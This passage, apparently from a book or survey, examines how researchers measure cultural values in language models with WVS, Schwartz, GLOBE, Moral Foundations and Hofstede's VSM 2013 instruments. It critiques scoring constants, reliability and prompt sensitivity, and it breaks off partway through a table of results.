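In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues objected to claims that language models perform like "humans", because most psychological research describes people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. They put WVS questions to GPT many times and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The farther a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. GPT also resembled people from WEIRD societies on a test of thinking style, in which respondents choose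 which two of three things belong together.

This is the best-known basis for the claim that models have Western values, although a model can resemble a country for other reasons, as with Mongolia in Liu and colleagues' study. Later studies have mostly tested the claim with a shorter list of questions and a map.

### Ten questions on two axes

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized the WVS in a map of countries. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country's position depends on ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable,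 and two short indices, one on political priorities and one on what children should learn.

To construct the map, researchers put respondents' answers on a common scale and apply principal component analysis. This technique, a relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sums of answers on which respondents differ most. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, the first two sums, PC1 and PC2, become the axes. The coordinates are then

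x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01,

and a country's position is the average of its respondents' positions, weighted to represent the population. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli repeated the procedure and found that the two components account for 39% of the variation in the answers. The map therefore omits more than half of what distinguishes respondents, even on these ten questions.

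Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed OpenAI's models on this map. The revised paper covers five models released between 2020 and 2024, and 107 countries and territories. They told each model that it was "an average human being", or used a similar phrase such as "world citizen", and asked it the ten questions in English. They averaged the results over ten such phrases, except for GPT-3, which got only one.

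GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average. The models were playing the role of an average human being, so these are not strictly their default answers. The results also suggest that the models played this role badly, because an accurate portrayal would have landed near the middle of the map.

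The researchers then told the model that it had been born in a particular country and lived there, a method called cultural prompting. The table gives the average distance between a model's position and each country's, before and after this prompting.

| Model | Distance with no country named | Distance with cultural prompting | Countries and territories that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
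| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The averages combine very different results for individual countries. For Jordan, cultural prompting cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland it raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. Finland had almost no room to improve, so some deterioration was likely, but 2.43 is larger than GPT-4o's average distance without cultural prompting. Tao and colleagues still recommend cultural prompting but warn users to check the results.

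Newer models show much the same pattern. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the approach with open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and found a Western-leaning default that naming a country partly corrects. Using software to search for better prompts improved the average further for some models, but the answers for some countries did not improve. Greco and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, when given no identity to represent, fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map. Both GPT-OSS models come from the same company as the models Tao tested, so they are weak evidence about models in general. GYROval, a 2026 test with newly written scenarios for the same two axes, covers twenty models.

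The number of countries on the map depends on how researchers treat missing data. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) aimed to follow Tao's procedure but kept only countries with complete data on all ten items, which left 88. Most of the excluded countries were European, as are GPT-4o's nearest neighbours on the map.

### Schwartz's circle and why he centred the scores

Hofstede started from country averages, whereas Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist in Jerusalem, started from individuals. He proposed that people everywhere recognize ten basic values and that acting on one makes some of the others easier to pursue and some harder. He arranged them in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, and back to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who wants power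 will usually want achievement too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as stimulation does with conformity.

If the circle is right, people's scores for neighbouring values should rise and fall together, and the correlation should weaken with distance around the circle. Surveys in many countries have broadly confirmed this order, although neighbouring values sometimes merge.

One of Schwartz's questionnaires, the PVQ-40, contains forty short descriptions of a person and what matters to that person. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 to 6. Suppose Ana gives security 6 and stimulation 5, and her average over all forty items is 5.5. Ben gives them 4 and 3, and his average is 3.5. On the raw scores Ana cares more about both. Schwartz subtracts each person's own average:

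centred score = score for the value − the person's average over all items.

Ana and Ben now both have +0.5 for security and −0.5 for stimulation. Schwartz centred the scores for two reasons. First, some people give high ratings to everything, a habit Hofstede also had to correct for in his country averages. Second, most people approve of all ten values, so their choices depend on which values they put first. But centred scores cannot show whether Ana really cares more than Ben about values in general.

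Language models may rate every admirable quality highly. If a model gives 6 to all forty descriptions, its centred scores are all zero, as they should be, because it has expressed no priorities. In *Who is GPT-3?* (2022), Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave GPT-3 a personality test and a short questionnaire based on Schwartz's values. Its value scores resembled those of human samples only when the researchers gave it its earlier answers. That makes sense if values are priorities, since a model that answers each item in isolation can't weigh it against the others.

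Recent evaluations have moved from questionnaires to situations. ValuePortrait (2025) uses human participants' judgements to link possible replies in realistic situations to Schwartz's values. STONIC compares how 35 configurations of open models respond to the PVQ-40 and to dilemmas from ValuePortrait and three other collections. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) compared each model's ranking of values from the questionnaire with its ranking from free-text responses, and found a median correlation of about 0.04 across 14 cases. A model's Schwartz profile therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers obtain it.

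Schwartz drew up a separate list of seven orientations for comparing societies, including embeddedness, hierarchy and harmony, because he did not assume that his circle of ten values would also describe countries. Evaluators who use the ten values and then compare a model with national averages mix his two theories.

### GLOBE and Moral Foundations Theory

GLOBE, the leadership programme that Hofstede criticized for having 18 dimensions, has nine, each measured twice. Its researchers surveyed about 17,000 middle managers in some 60 societies. For each dimension, the managers described how things are in their society (practices) and how they should be (values). On most dimensions, societies that scored higher on practices scored lower on values. Managers in very hierarchical societies, for instance, tended to want less hierarchy.

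In 2024, Karinshak and colleagues published LLM-GLOBE, a benchmark that adapts this framework to compare American and Chinese models. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, it evaluates open-ended text, so a model does more than choose a number. Half of the original questionnaire still transfers badly because respondents have to describe their own society, as when a manager in Peru reports how people there treat their superiors, and a model with no country to represent has no society to describe.

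The moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues proposed in Moral Foundations Theory that moral judgements rest on a few psychological foundations, which cultures develop in different ways. The original foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A revision led by Atari, with evidence from 25 populations, split fairness into equality and proportionality. The new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements, six for each foundation. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them, and a foundation's score is the average of its six ratings.

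MoralBench (2024) tests models with material based on this theory. Greco and colleagues used the MFQ-2 itself. They defined ten cultural variables, such as religiosity and national pride, and had gpt-oss-20B describe a fictional person for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. A model then answered the questionnaire as each of these people. When the model chose where these people lived, it favoured North America and Europe, and the United States most of all.

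They also placed these invented people on the Inglehart–Welzel map, where the happy and trusting ones ended up on the self-expression side. This is a weak test of whether a model understands cultures, because the map uses questions about happiness and trust, and the descriptions of these people already included both traits.

### Why the scores cannot be converted

Didenko and colleagues argue that scores on the frameworks of Hofstede, Schwartz, and Inglehart and Welzel cannot be converted into one another. Their example is that a score for Schwartz's self-direction does not correspond to any position on a scale from sacred to secular. Like height and shoe size, scores on different frameworks are related, so one helps to predict another, but no formula converts between them.

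| Framework | Unit of analysis | Source items | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS, question by question | People in national samples | Survey questions, 238 of them in Arora's study | Arora and colleagues; Atari and colleagues |
| Inglehart–Welzel map | Countries, from individuals' answers | Ten WVS indicators | Tao and colleagues; Greco and colleagues; GYROval |
| Schwartz's ten values | Individuals | Forty descriptions of people in the PVQ-40 | Miotto and colleagues; ValuePortrait; STONIC |
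| GLOBE | Societies | Managers' answers on how things are and should be | LLM-GLOBE |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Individuals | 36 statements in the MFQ-2 | MoralBench; Greco and colleagues |

Schwartz's scale and the Inglehart–Welzel map have different zero points. Zero is a person's own average on Schwartz's scale and close to the average of everyone surveyed on the map. A model that moves up on one need not move on the other. Converting map positions to Schwartz scores would also require information that is lost on the map, since two people at the same point may have answered its ten questions differently.

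Dimensions with the same name may not measure the same thing. Hofstede and GLOBE both have a dimension called uncertainty avoidance, but countries that score high on Hofstede's version tend to score low on GLOBE's measure of practices. A model described as "high in uncertainty avoidance" could therefore resemble Greece or Switzerland, depending on the questionnaire.

Researchers can estimate how two frameworks are related if the same respondents complete both. Some country scores correlate across frameworks, and Johnson and colleagues cite this agreement in defence of national comparisons. But assuming that a relation between country averages also holds between models would be a version of the ecological fallacy. Greco and colleagues linked the frameworks differently. They had a language model rate how each of 32 possible answers about culture bears on the six moral foundations, and anthropologists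 approved the ratings. The link therefore depends on a model's ratings of how human values fit together, which is close to what the evaluation was supposed to examine.

Didenko and colleagues conclude that comparing instruments is meaningless unless one specifies a framework. This is slightly too strong, because a researcher could give twenty models two tests and check whether a predicted relation appears, for example whether models that score high on Schwartz's self-direction also score high on self-expression on the map. Agreement would be evidence that both tests measure something real about the models. The researcher still could not average the two scores or equate one model's 0.5 on the first test with another's 1.2 on the second.

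## Scoring a language model with Hofstede's questionnaire

Researchers usually place a language model on Hofstede's dimensions by giving it the VSM 2013 and putting its answers into six formulas. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 content questions and six about the respondent's sex, age, education, occupation and nationality. Ten of the 24 concern an ideal job. Respondents rate, for example, how important it would be to have interesting work, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). Later questions, also with five numbered options, ask about private life, health, happiness and the running of organizations.

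Each dimension uses four questions. In the formulas from Hofstede and Minkov's manual, m07 is the mean answer to question 7. Each dimension has its own constant C.

| Dimension | Formula | What the four questions ask about, in the order of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C | Being consulted by the boss; having a boss one can respect; how often subordinates fear to contradict the boss; whether nobody should have two bosses |
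| Individualism | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C | Job security; time for personal life; a job that family and friends respect; interesting work |
| Masculinity | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C | Pleasant colleagues; recognition; living in a desirable area; chances for promotion |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C | State of health; feeling nervous; whether a good manager can lack some answers; whether employees must never break company rules |
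| Long-term orientation | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C | Doing a service to a friend; thrift; national pride; whether persistent effort brings results |
| Indulgence | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C | Having few desires; time for fun; being prevented from doing what one wants; happiness |

Low numbers mean high importance, so the power distance score rises if people care little about being consulted (a high m07) and a lot about having a boss they can respect (a low m02). It also rises if they report that subordinates are often afraid and agree that nobody should have two bosses.

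The positive and negative weights in each formula sum to zero, so a respondent who picks the same number on all 24 questions scores exactly the constant C on every dimension. A language model that answers 3 to every question still receives a complete cultural profile, but one made up only of these constants.

Small copying errors also matter with weights this large. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints the second weight for masculinity as 25, while the manual has 35. If the paper's calculations also used 25, each step of difference between m08 and m10 changed the masculinity score by 25 points instead of 35.

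### A worked example

Suppose a model gives these answers to the four questions on power distance:

| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 07, being consulted by the boss | Very important | 2 |
| 02, a boss one can respect | Of utmost importance | 1 |
| 20, subordinates afraid to contradict the boss | Sometimes | 3 |
| 23, avoid having two bosses | Agree | 2 |

Its score is 35(2 − 1) + 25(3 − 2) + C = 60 + C.

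Hofstede's published scores for power distance are 40 for the United States and 80 for China. If C is zero, the model scores 60, halfway between them. If it rates being consulted "of utmost importance" instead of "very important", its score drops to 25, below the American score. If it instead changes only its answer about how often subordinates are afraid, from "sometimes" to "usually", its score rises to 85, above China's. Changing the answer to any of the 24 questions by one step shifts a score by 25, 35 or 40 points. Models' answers often change by a step when researchers reword a question or reorder its options.

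The formulas work better for groups of people. The manual recommends about 50 respondents per country and advises against using fewer than 20. In a sample of 50, one person changing one answer by one step moves the score by less than a point. Group averages also lie much closer together than individual answers. According to the manual, country scores on the power distance index normally span about 100 points, but a single respondent could score anywhere from −240 to 240 before C is added.

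Uncertainty avoidance is awkward to score because the larger weight in its formula applies to questions about health and nervousness. A model that answers "very good" for health (1) and "never" for nervousness (5) gets 40(1 − 5) = −160 from these two answers. One that answers "fair" and "sometimes" gets 0. This 160-point difference is larger than the normal range between countries, and it reflects how the two models answer questions about a body they don't have.

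### What the constant does

The constant C adds the same amount to every country's score, so it does not affect comparisons within one survey. Researchers may choose any value, for instance one that puts their scores between 0 and 100. They need a particular value only to compare new scores with Hofstede's published ones. To find it, they include a country that Hofstede had already scored and shift all the new scores by the amount that gives that country its old score.

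A survey of nurses in the Netherlands and in a country that Hofstede never covered might give power distance scores of −20 for the Dutch nurses and 15 for the others before C is added. The published Dutch score is 38, so C must be 58, and the new country gets 73. This works only if the two groups are matched, meaning alike in age, sex, education and anything else besides nationality that could affect their answers. It also assumes that nurses differ from IBM employees by the same amount in both countries.

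Researchers have skipped this step with human respondents too. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa gave an earlier version of the questionnaire, the VSM 94, to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah. The results did not match the scores of IBM's Arab employees from around 1970, and they published the comparison in 2012 under the title "In for a surprise". Hofstede replied that they had compared apples with oranges, and that their surprise "would only have been justified if the scores had been similar". He did see value in the differences among the seven groups of students, which were matched with one another. He wrote that studies of new populations usually reproduce the differences between countries' scores but should not be expected to reproduce the scores themselves.

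A language model has no matched human sample, since no group of Dutch people, for example, resembles GPT-4 in everything except nationality. C therefore can't be determined. The model in the worked example scored 60 + C, which equals the American score if C is −20 and the Chinese score if C is 20. Each dimension has its own constant, so one could choose the six constants to put any model at a distance of zero from any country.

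C, which nobody has measured, can even change which of two models is closer to a country. Suppose one model scores 20 and another 60 on power distance before C is added, and China scores 80. If C is 0, the second model is closer to China, 20 points away while the first is 60 away. If C is 50, the models score 70 and 110, and the first is closer, 10 points away while the second is 30 away. The gap between the models is 40 points in both cases.

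Masoud and colleagues acknowledged that they did not have the exact constants behind the published scores. Partly for this reason, they compared a model's ranking of several regions and ignored the distances between them. Using the ranking avoids the problem as long as all the ranked scores share the same constant.

### Whether one model can have a country's score

Hofstede's formulas assume that the respondents are a sample from a society. The official website's page on the *Values Survey Module* allows free academic use only if researchers compare matched samples from two or more societies. It excludes comparisons of individuals, occupations or organizations. According to the page, people can compute their personal scores, but these "do not reveal your culture."

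Calling one person's score "power distance" commits the ecological fallacy, because the evidence for that label comes from country averages and does not extend to an individual's answers.

Evaluators often ask a model the same questions several times and average the answers. Masoud and colleagues averaged five runs, each with a different seed, a number that determines the random choices a program makes. More runs give a more precise estimate of one model's average answer, but they don't produce the equivalent of a national sample. Repeated runs of one model differ only because of those random choices, whereas people in a country also differ in upbringing, work, age and politics.

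Evaluators also control how much the runs vary, using two settings. Temperature determines how often a model picks a less likely word, and top-p limits its choice to the most likely words. In an appendix to the first version of *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Masoud and colleagues give their default settings for GPT-3.5 as a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0. A top-p of 0 should leave only the single most likely word, so five seeds would produce nearly the same answers. They report that GPT-3.5 matched the human rankings better with a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 1. Those settings should also select the most likely word every time, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. A few small differences in the answers may have been enough to reorder the regions.

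A researcher can get more varied answers by having the model play many different people. This makes the average more like a country's average, but it measures how the model portrays people instead of how it answers by default.

### What studies of models found

In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (2023), Yong Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT Hofstede's questions in five languages. When the prompt set an American context, its answers agreed strongly with American culture, but it adapted less well to other contexts. English prompts also made its answers for different countries more alike and closer to the American ones.

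Masoud and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 against the published scores of the United States, China and the Arab countries. First they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the questions in English, Chinese and Arabic without naming a country, and treated each language as a stand-in for a region. Then they asked all three models, in English, to act as a person from each region. They took the translations from the official website, which publishes volunteers' translations "without quality control", according to its *VSM 2013* page. Some differences between languages could therefore come from the translations.

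To compare the two rankings on each dimension, the researchers used Kendall's tau. It checks for every pair of regions whether the rankings agree on which is higher. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs,

so τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows the averages over the dimensions.

| Model | Questions in three languages, no country named | Acting as a person from each region |
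|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.06 | −0.39 |
| Llama 2 | Not tested | −0.73 |

The test gives little evidence that GPT-4 knew the order of the regions, although it had the highest average of the three models and Masoud and colleagues concluded that it handled cultural differences best. Three regions have only six possible orders, so a model that ordered them at random would get a perfect score on a given dimension one time in six. Over six dimensions, that model's average would typically fall within about 0.26 of zero, as both of GPT-4's averages did. Llama 2's average is harder to attribute to chance, because Llama 2 mostly ordered the regions backwards.

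The study's finding that GPT-4 did especially well on China is also weaker than it looks. When acting as people from the three regions, GPT-4 ranked China incorrectly on 33% of the dimensions, but it ranked the United States and the Arab countries incorrectly on all of them. Ties aside, this means that wherever GPT-4 ranked China correctly, it swapped the other two.

A single answer can have a large effect on a score. Masoud and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 2, one tuned by its developers on English conversations and the other tuned on Chinese. Asked how often it was happy, the Chinese version answered "never" as a Chinese person and "sometimes" as an American. In the indulgence formula, this difference alone puts the two countries 80 points apart. The English version would not answer the question on national pride for China or the Arab countries. That question is part of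 the long-term orientation formula, and the study reports no result for Llama 2 on that dimension.

CulturePark, a 2024 project by Cheng Li and colleagues, used the questionnaire to check whether training had changed a model. Li and colleagues had language models play people from different cultures talking to one another, and collected 41,000 training examples from the conversations. They used these to fine-tune, or train further, eight versions of GPT-3.5 for different cultures. The new versions came closer to the human scores on the VSM 2013 than GPT-4 did, but this result compares distances to countries, so it depends on the constants in Hofstede's formulas. The versions also matched or beat GPT-4 on content moderation, such as recognizing offensive text, which is better evidence that the training was useful because it does not involve those formulas.

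Nicholas Sukiennik and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested ten models on twenty countries and found that the answers clustered around the middle. Cautious answers would produce this result, since a model that stays near the middle option scores close to the constant C on every dimension. A moderate profile also lies closer to countries with moderate scores, regardless of what the model has learned about them. The researchers designed a measure to allow for this skew. On that measure, the models were closest to the United States, and models from both China and elsewhere aligned better with the United States than with China.

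*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (December 2025) reported similar results for newer models. The answers of DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, both from a Chinese company, and of OpenAI's GPT-5 were close to the American scores. None of the three came close to the Chinese scores, even when the researchers wrote the prompt in Chinese or told the model to answer as a Chinese person. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did respond to both changes and reached acceptable agreement with each country's scores. GPT-4's answers were closer to China's scores when it was asked in English, which fits Masoud's result but not the usual expectation that models default to American answers.

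These studies make it unlikely that a model simply inherits the values of the country where its developers work. They are weaker evidence that models hold American values. If researchers use the same constants for every model, a poor choice would push all the models towards the same countries, and agreement between the models would not reveal the error. Studies that use the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as Tao and colleagues', are firmer evidence of a Western default, because they calculate the positions of models and countries from the same questions on the same scale.

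### Whether the questionnaire works on people

All these comparisons assume that the VSM 2013 measures Hofstede's dimensions in humans. Gerlach and Eriksson tested this assumption with data from a larger project. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) asked 22,863 people how others should react to someone who breaks a norm, for instance by listening to music on headphones at a funeral. The survey also included the twelve VSM 2013 questions on individualism, power distance and indulgence.

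Cronbach's alpha here measures whether countries that score high on one of a dimension's four questions also tend to score high on the other three. For four items on a common scale,

α = 4r / (1 + 3r),

where r is the average correlation between pairs of items across countries, after reversing the items that have a minus sign in the formula. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be above 0.70, which requires an average correlation of about 0.37. In the next table, the average correlations follow from the alphas. The last two columns compare the new country scores with the official ones.

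| Dimension | Alpha | Average correlation between items | Correlation with official scores | Countries in that comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 51 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 51 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 48 |

Answers to the four questions on individualism are practically unrelated. Alpha is negative for power distance because countries that score high on one of its questions tend to score slightly low on the others. Adding such answers together mixes several things, which partly cancel out. All three correlations with the official scores are weak enough to be compatible with zero, given sampling error.

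Some single questions correlated better with the official scores than the full scales did. The question on having two bosses correlated at 0.54 with official power distance. It is the only one of the four power distance questions that resembles an original IBM item. Although the importance of time for personal life is supposed to indicate individualism, answers to that question correlated at −0.20 with official individualism.

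Gerlach and Eriksson's respondents may have been poorly suited to the questionnaire, since about 79% were students, many of whom had probably never had a boss for long, and the samples came mainly from large cities. The researchers repeated the consistency analysis with 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, who were much better matched across countries, and still got alphas of only 0.13, −0.34 and 0.37. They also compared the respondents' answers about independence and obedience with those of national samples in the WVS. The correlation across 46 countries was 0.65, so the samples did reflect real national differences on another measure of values. Inexperience could still have affected answers to the work questions, but it does not explain the poor result for indulgence, whose questions are about private life.

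Hofstede had faced a similar challenge in 2001, when Paul Spector, Cary Cooper and Kate Sparks tested the VSM 94 in 23 countries and found mostly poor alphas, some of them negative. According to Gerlach and Eriksson, Hofstede replied that the scales had to be reliable because the validity of the country scores was well established, and that poorly matched samples might explain the result. Spector and Cooper then accounted for differences in their respondents' backgrounds, but the scales performed no better.

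Hofstede is right that scores consisting only of random error would not keep correlating with other facts about countries. Four dissimilar questions can also sometimes predict something well even if they don't vary together. But most of his evidence for validity concerned the original IBM scores, so it could not show that a later questionnaire with different questions measured the same dimensions. Even the manual for the VSM 2013 says that nobody can prove the reliability of the new scores in advance. Gerlach and Eriksson's results count against the possibility that the scales reproduce the official scores despite being inconsistent, at least for the three dimensions they tested.

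They also had to explain why the meta-analysis by Taras and his co-authors had found a closer match. One explanation was the use of other questionnaires. A reviewer also suggested that studies which failed to match Hofstede's scores may have been less likely to be published, which would make the average match look better than it was.

### Two instruments in one comparison

Researchers who compare a model's VSM 2013 answers with the official country scores are comparing results from different questionnaires. Masoud and colleagues call their benchmark the "original VSM13 values", but the scores come mainly from the IBM surveys, later extensions of those surveys and the World Values Survey, not from people who answered the VSM 2013.

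If a model exactly reproduced the average answers of Gerlach and Eriksson's respondents in every country, its power distance scores would correlate with the official ones at only 0.17. An evaluator would probably conclude that even this model represented the countries poorly. A low cultural alignment score on this questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model portrays people badly. A high score would be puzzling, and might mean that the model had learned the published scores or the stereotypes that go with them.

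Researchers also need to state which official country scores they used. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* warns that the consultancy has updated the scores on its website and that nobody should cite them as Hofstede's original IBM results. Two studies could get the same answers from a model to the same questions and still report different distances between the model and a country because they took the country's scores from different sources.

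### Comparisons that remain possible

Researchers can still use the questionnaire to compare models. If two models answer the same questions under the same conditions, C cancels out when you subtract one score from the other. The comparison can show whether an update changed a model's answers, or whether one model consistently gives job security more weight than another. Reporting the answers to each question would be more informative than reporting a difference on "individualism", since the four questions hardly vary together across countries and may not across models either. With ten or more models, a researcher could calculate alpha to test whether they do.

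A defender could also argue that language models solve Hofstede's matching problem. A researcher can ask one model to answer as a 22-year-old female student from Peru and then as one from Japan, with every other word unchanged. No human survey matches its respondents this closely. The constant also cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the researcher can check whether the gap resembles the one between real students from the two countries. This is a reasonable use of the questionnaire, but it tests how well the model portrays people, not which values it expresses by default.

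For that test, Gerlach and Eriksson's data would be a better standard than the official scores. The data are public, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those that people in 57 countries gave to the same questions, without using Hofstede's formulas. The data cover only twelve of the 24 questions, and most respondents were city students surveyed in 2019 and 2020, so the model would have to portray students of that time.

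## What happens when a language model answers a survey

To survey a language model, an evaluator writes a prompt containing the survey question. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, a program picks words according to those probabilities, and the evaluator converts the resulting text into a numerical score. The evaluator has choices at each step, and most of them can change the score.

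In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) examined several of these choices together. They put 63 questions, 24 from the VSM 2013 and 39 from the WVS, to ten models in eleven languages. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered between November 2024 and April 2025. The researchers asked each model every version of each question twelve times.

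### Answering as a person or as a program

GPT-4 was asked how important leisure time is in its life, with no instruction about who it was. Sometimes it chose 1, very important. At other times it chose 4, not at all important, and explained that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure. The average of the two is 2.5, which matches neither answer. The study's preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), reports similar switching in the other models. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté therefore excluded prompts without an identity from most of their analysis and told the models to reply "from the perspective of a human" or as a person of a named nationality. These instructions make the answers easier to interpret, but the answers no longer show how the models respond by default.

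The instruction also affects how often a model answers. GPT-4 gave a usable number 55% of the time when given no identity, 75% when told to answer as a human, and 96% when an English prompt named a nationality. When told to answer as a human, it answered 91% of the questions in English but only 36% in Persian. Qwen always answered. The missing answers are concentrated on particular topics. Across the ten models, the question on national pride got the fewest usable replies, followed by the one on whether abortion is justifiable.

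Evaluators have to decide how to score questions that a model declines to answer. The preprint *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) reports entering a neutral 3 for questions about feelings and health that models often decline. In Hofstede's formula for uncertainty avoidance, though, a 3 for health gives a score 80 points higher than "very good" would. Evaluators can't leave the question out either, because the formula needs all four answers.

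### The order and the labels of the options

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) tested the effect of reversing the order of the answer options. They gave five models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and told them to answer as a married, well-educated man under 50 from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. With English prompts, GPT-4o matched the Bangladeshi survey answer on eight of the ten questions in the original order and on four in the reversed order. DeepSeek-R1, answering as a German, fell from seven matches to four. Mistral Large 2, answering as a Bangladeshi, rose from two to four.

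Some of this may be random, because there were only ten questions and the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. But other researchers have found the same problem with far more questions. Didenko and colleagues review several of these experiments, including one in which Zheng and colleagues gave models a balanced set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C. Removing the letters made GPT-3.5's choices much more even, so the letter mattered more than the position.

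Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave survey questions to 43 language models and found that the models tended to choose the answer labeled "A". After the researchers corrected for the labels and order of the answers, the models' choices were close to random. If that is right, much of what earlier evaluators had read as opinion in those models was a tendency to pick a particular letter. The result may not hold for newer models, which evaluators would have to test in the same way.

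Researchers usually correct for position bias by asking each question with the options in every position and averaging the results. This doubles the number of queries for a question with two options. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't help. Brucks and Toubia tried this with GPT-4, which chose the same position up to 92% of the time, and they removed the bias only by averaging over 32 versions of the prompt.

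### Wording, language and a named country

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even if the meaning stays the same. Johnson asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, how important religion was in its life and then how unimportant it was, and the answers differed. Small changes to a question about family also changed the answers of LaMDA, another Google model from that year.

Moore and colleagues found larger and later models fairly consistent across paraphrases, though less so on controversial topics, which make up most of what value surveys cover. Restoring a survey's original wording can also help. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* compared the noise in models' answers with the differences between models. For the least stable question, the noise was 1.45 times as large as the differences. With the survey's own wording, the ratio fell but was still 0.95.

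Tao and colleagues' map positions provide some of the better evidence for a Western default, but the team acknowledges that its results may depend on how it worded the prompts and on its use of English.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that naming a country in an English prompt brought models' answers closer to those of people there than asking for a human's answer in the country's language, on average across the countries they studied. Doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Evaluators have often assumed that language is enough, so that a model asked in Japanese will express Japanese values. None of the prompts removed a general lean towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, which all ten models shared, including those from China.

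Language does change the answers, even if it doesn't make them more representative. Zhong and colleagues found that models were fairly consistent within one language but could give different answers to the same question in English and Chinese. (The size of the model also mattered. Versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters differed more from one another than Llama 2 did from Mixtral, a model from another company.)

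Part of the effect comes from the translations. The WVS asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. In the preprint's back-translations, the official German version asks about sex "with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships", and the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal or marital relationship. A model that gives stricter answers in Arabic may be answering a different question. People in Germany and Egypt answered these versions, so an evaluator has good reason to use them when comparing a model with either population, but they are poorly suited to testing whether the model's values change with the language.

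### Picking words and reasoning first

Models usually give the same reply when a prompt is repeated exactly. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, 87% of the replies to a given prompt matched the most common reply, even though most runs used a temperature of 1. The figure was 94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 76% for Llama 3.1. A temperature of 0 is supposed to give the same reply every time but often doesn't. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts because of how servers batch requests.

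Asking the same question again therefore adds little. Žatuchin, another researcher they cite, estimated that the reliability coefficient for scores on a test given to models rose only from 0.347 to 0.365 as the number of repeats increased from one to twenty. Repeating a question averages out the randomness in how the model picks words, but it doesn't reduce the effects of wording, order and language.

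How the program picks words can still matter a great deal if the model writes more than a number. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 WVS questions. He compared sampling, in which the program sometimes picks less likely words, with greedy decoding, in which it always picks the most likely one. He also compared bare scores with answers that the model gave after its reasons. To measure how far a model was from a country, he scaled all answers from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between the model's answers and the country's mean answers. By this measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

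| Model | Score only, greedy | Score only, sampled | Reasons first, greedy | Reasons first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
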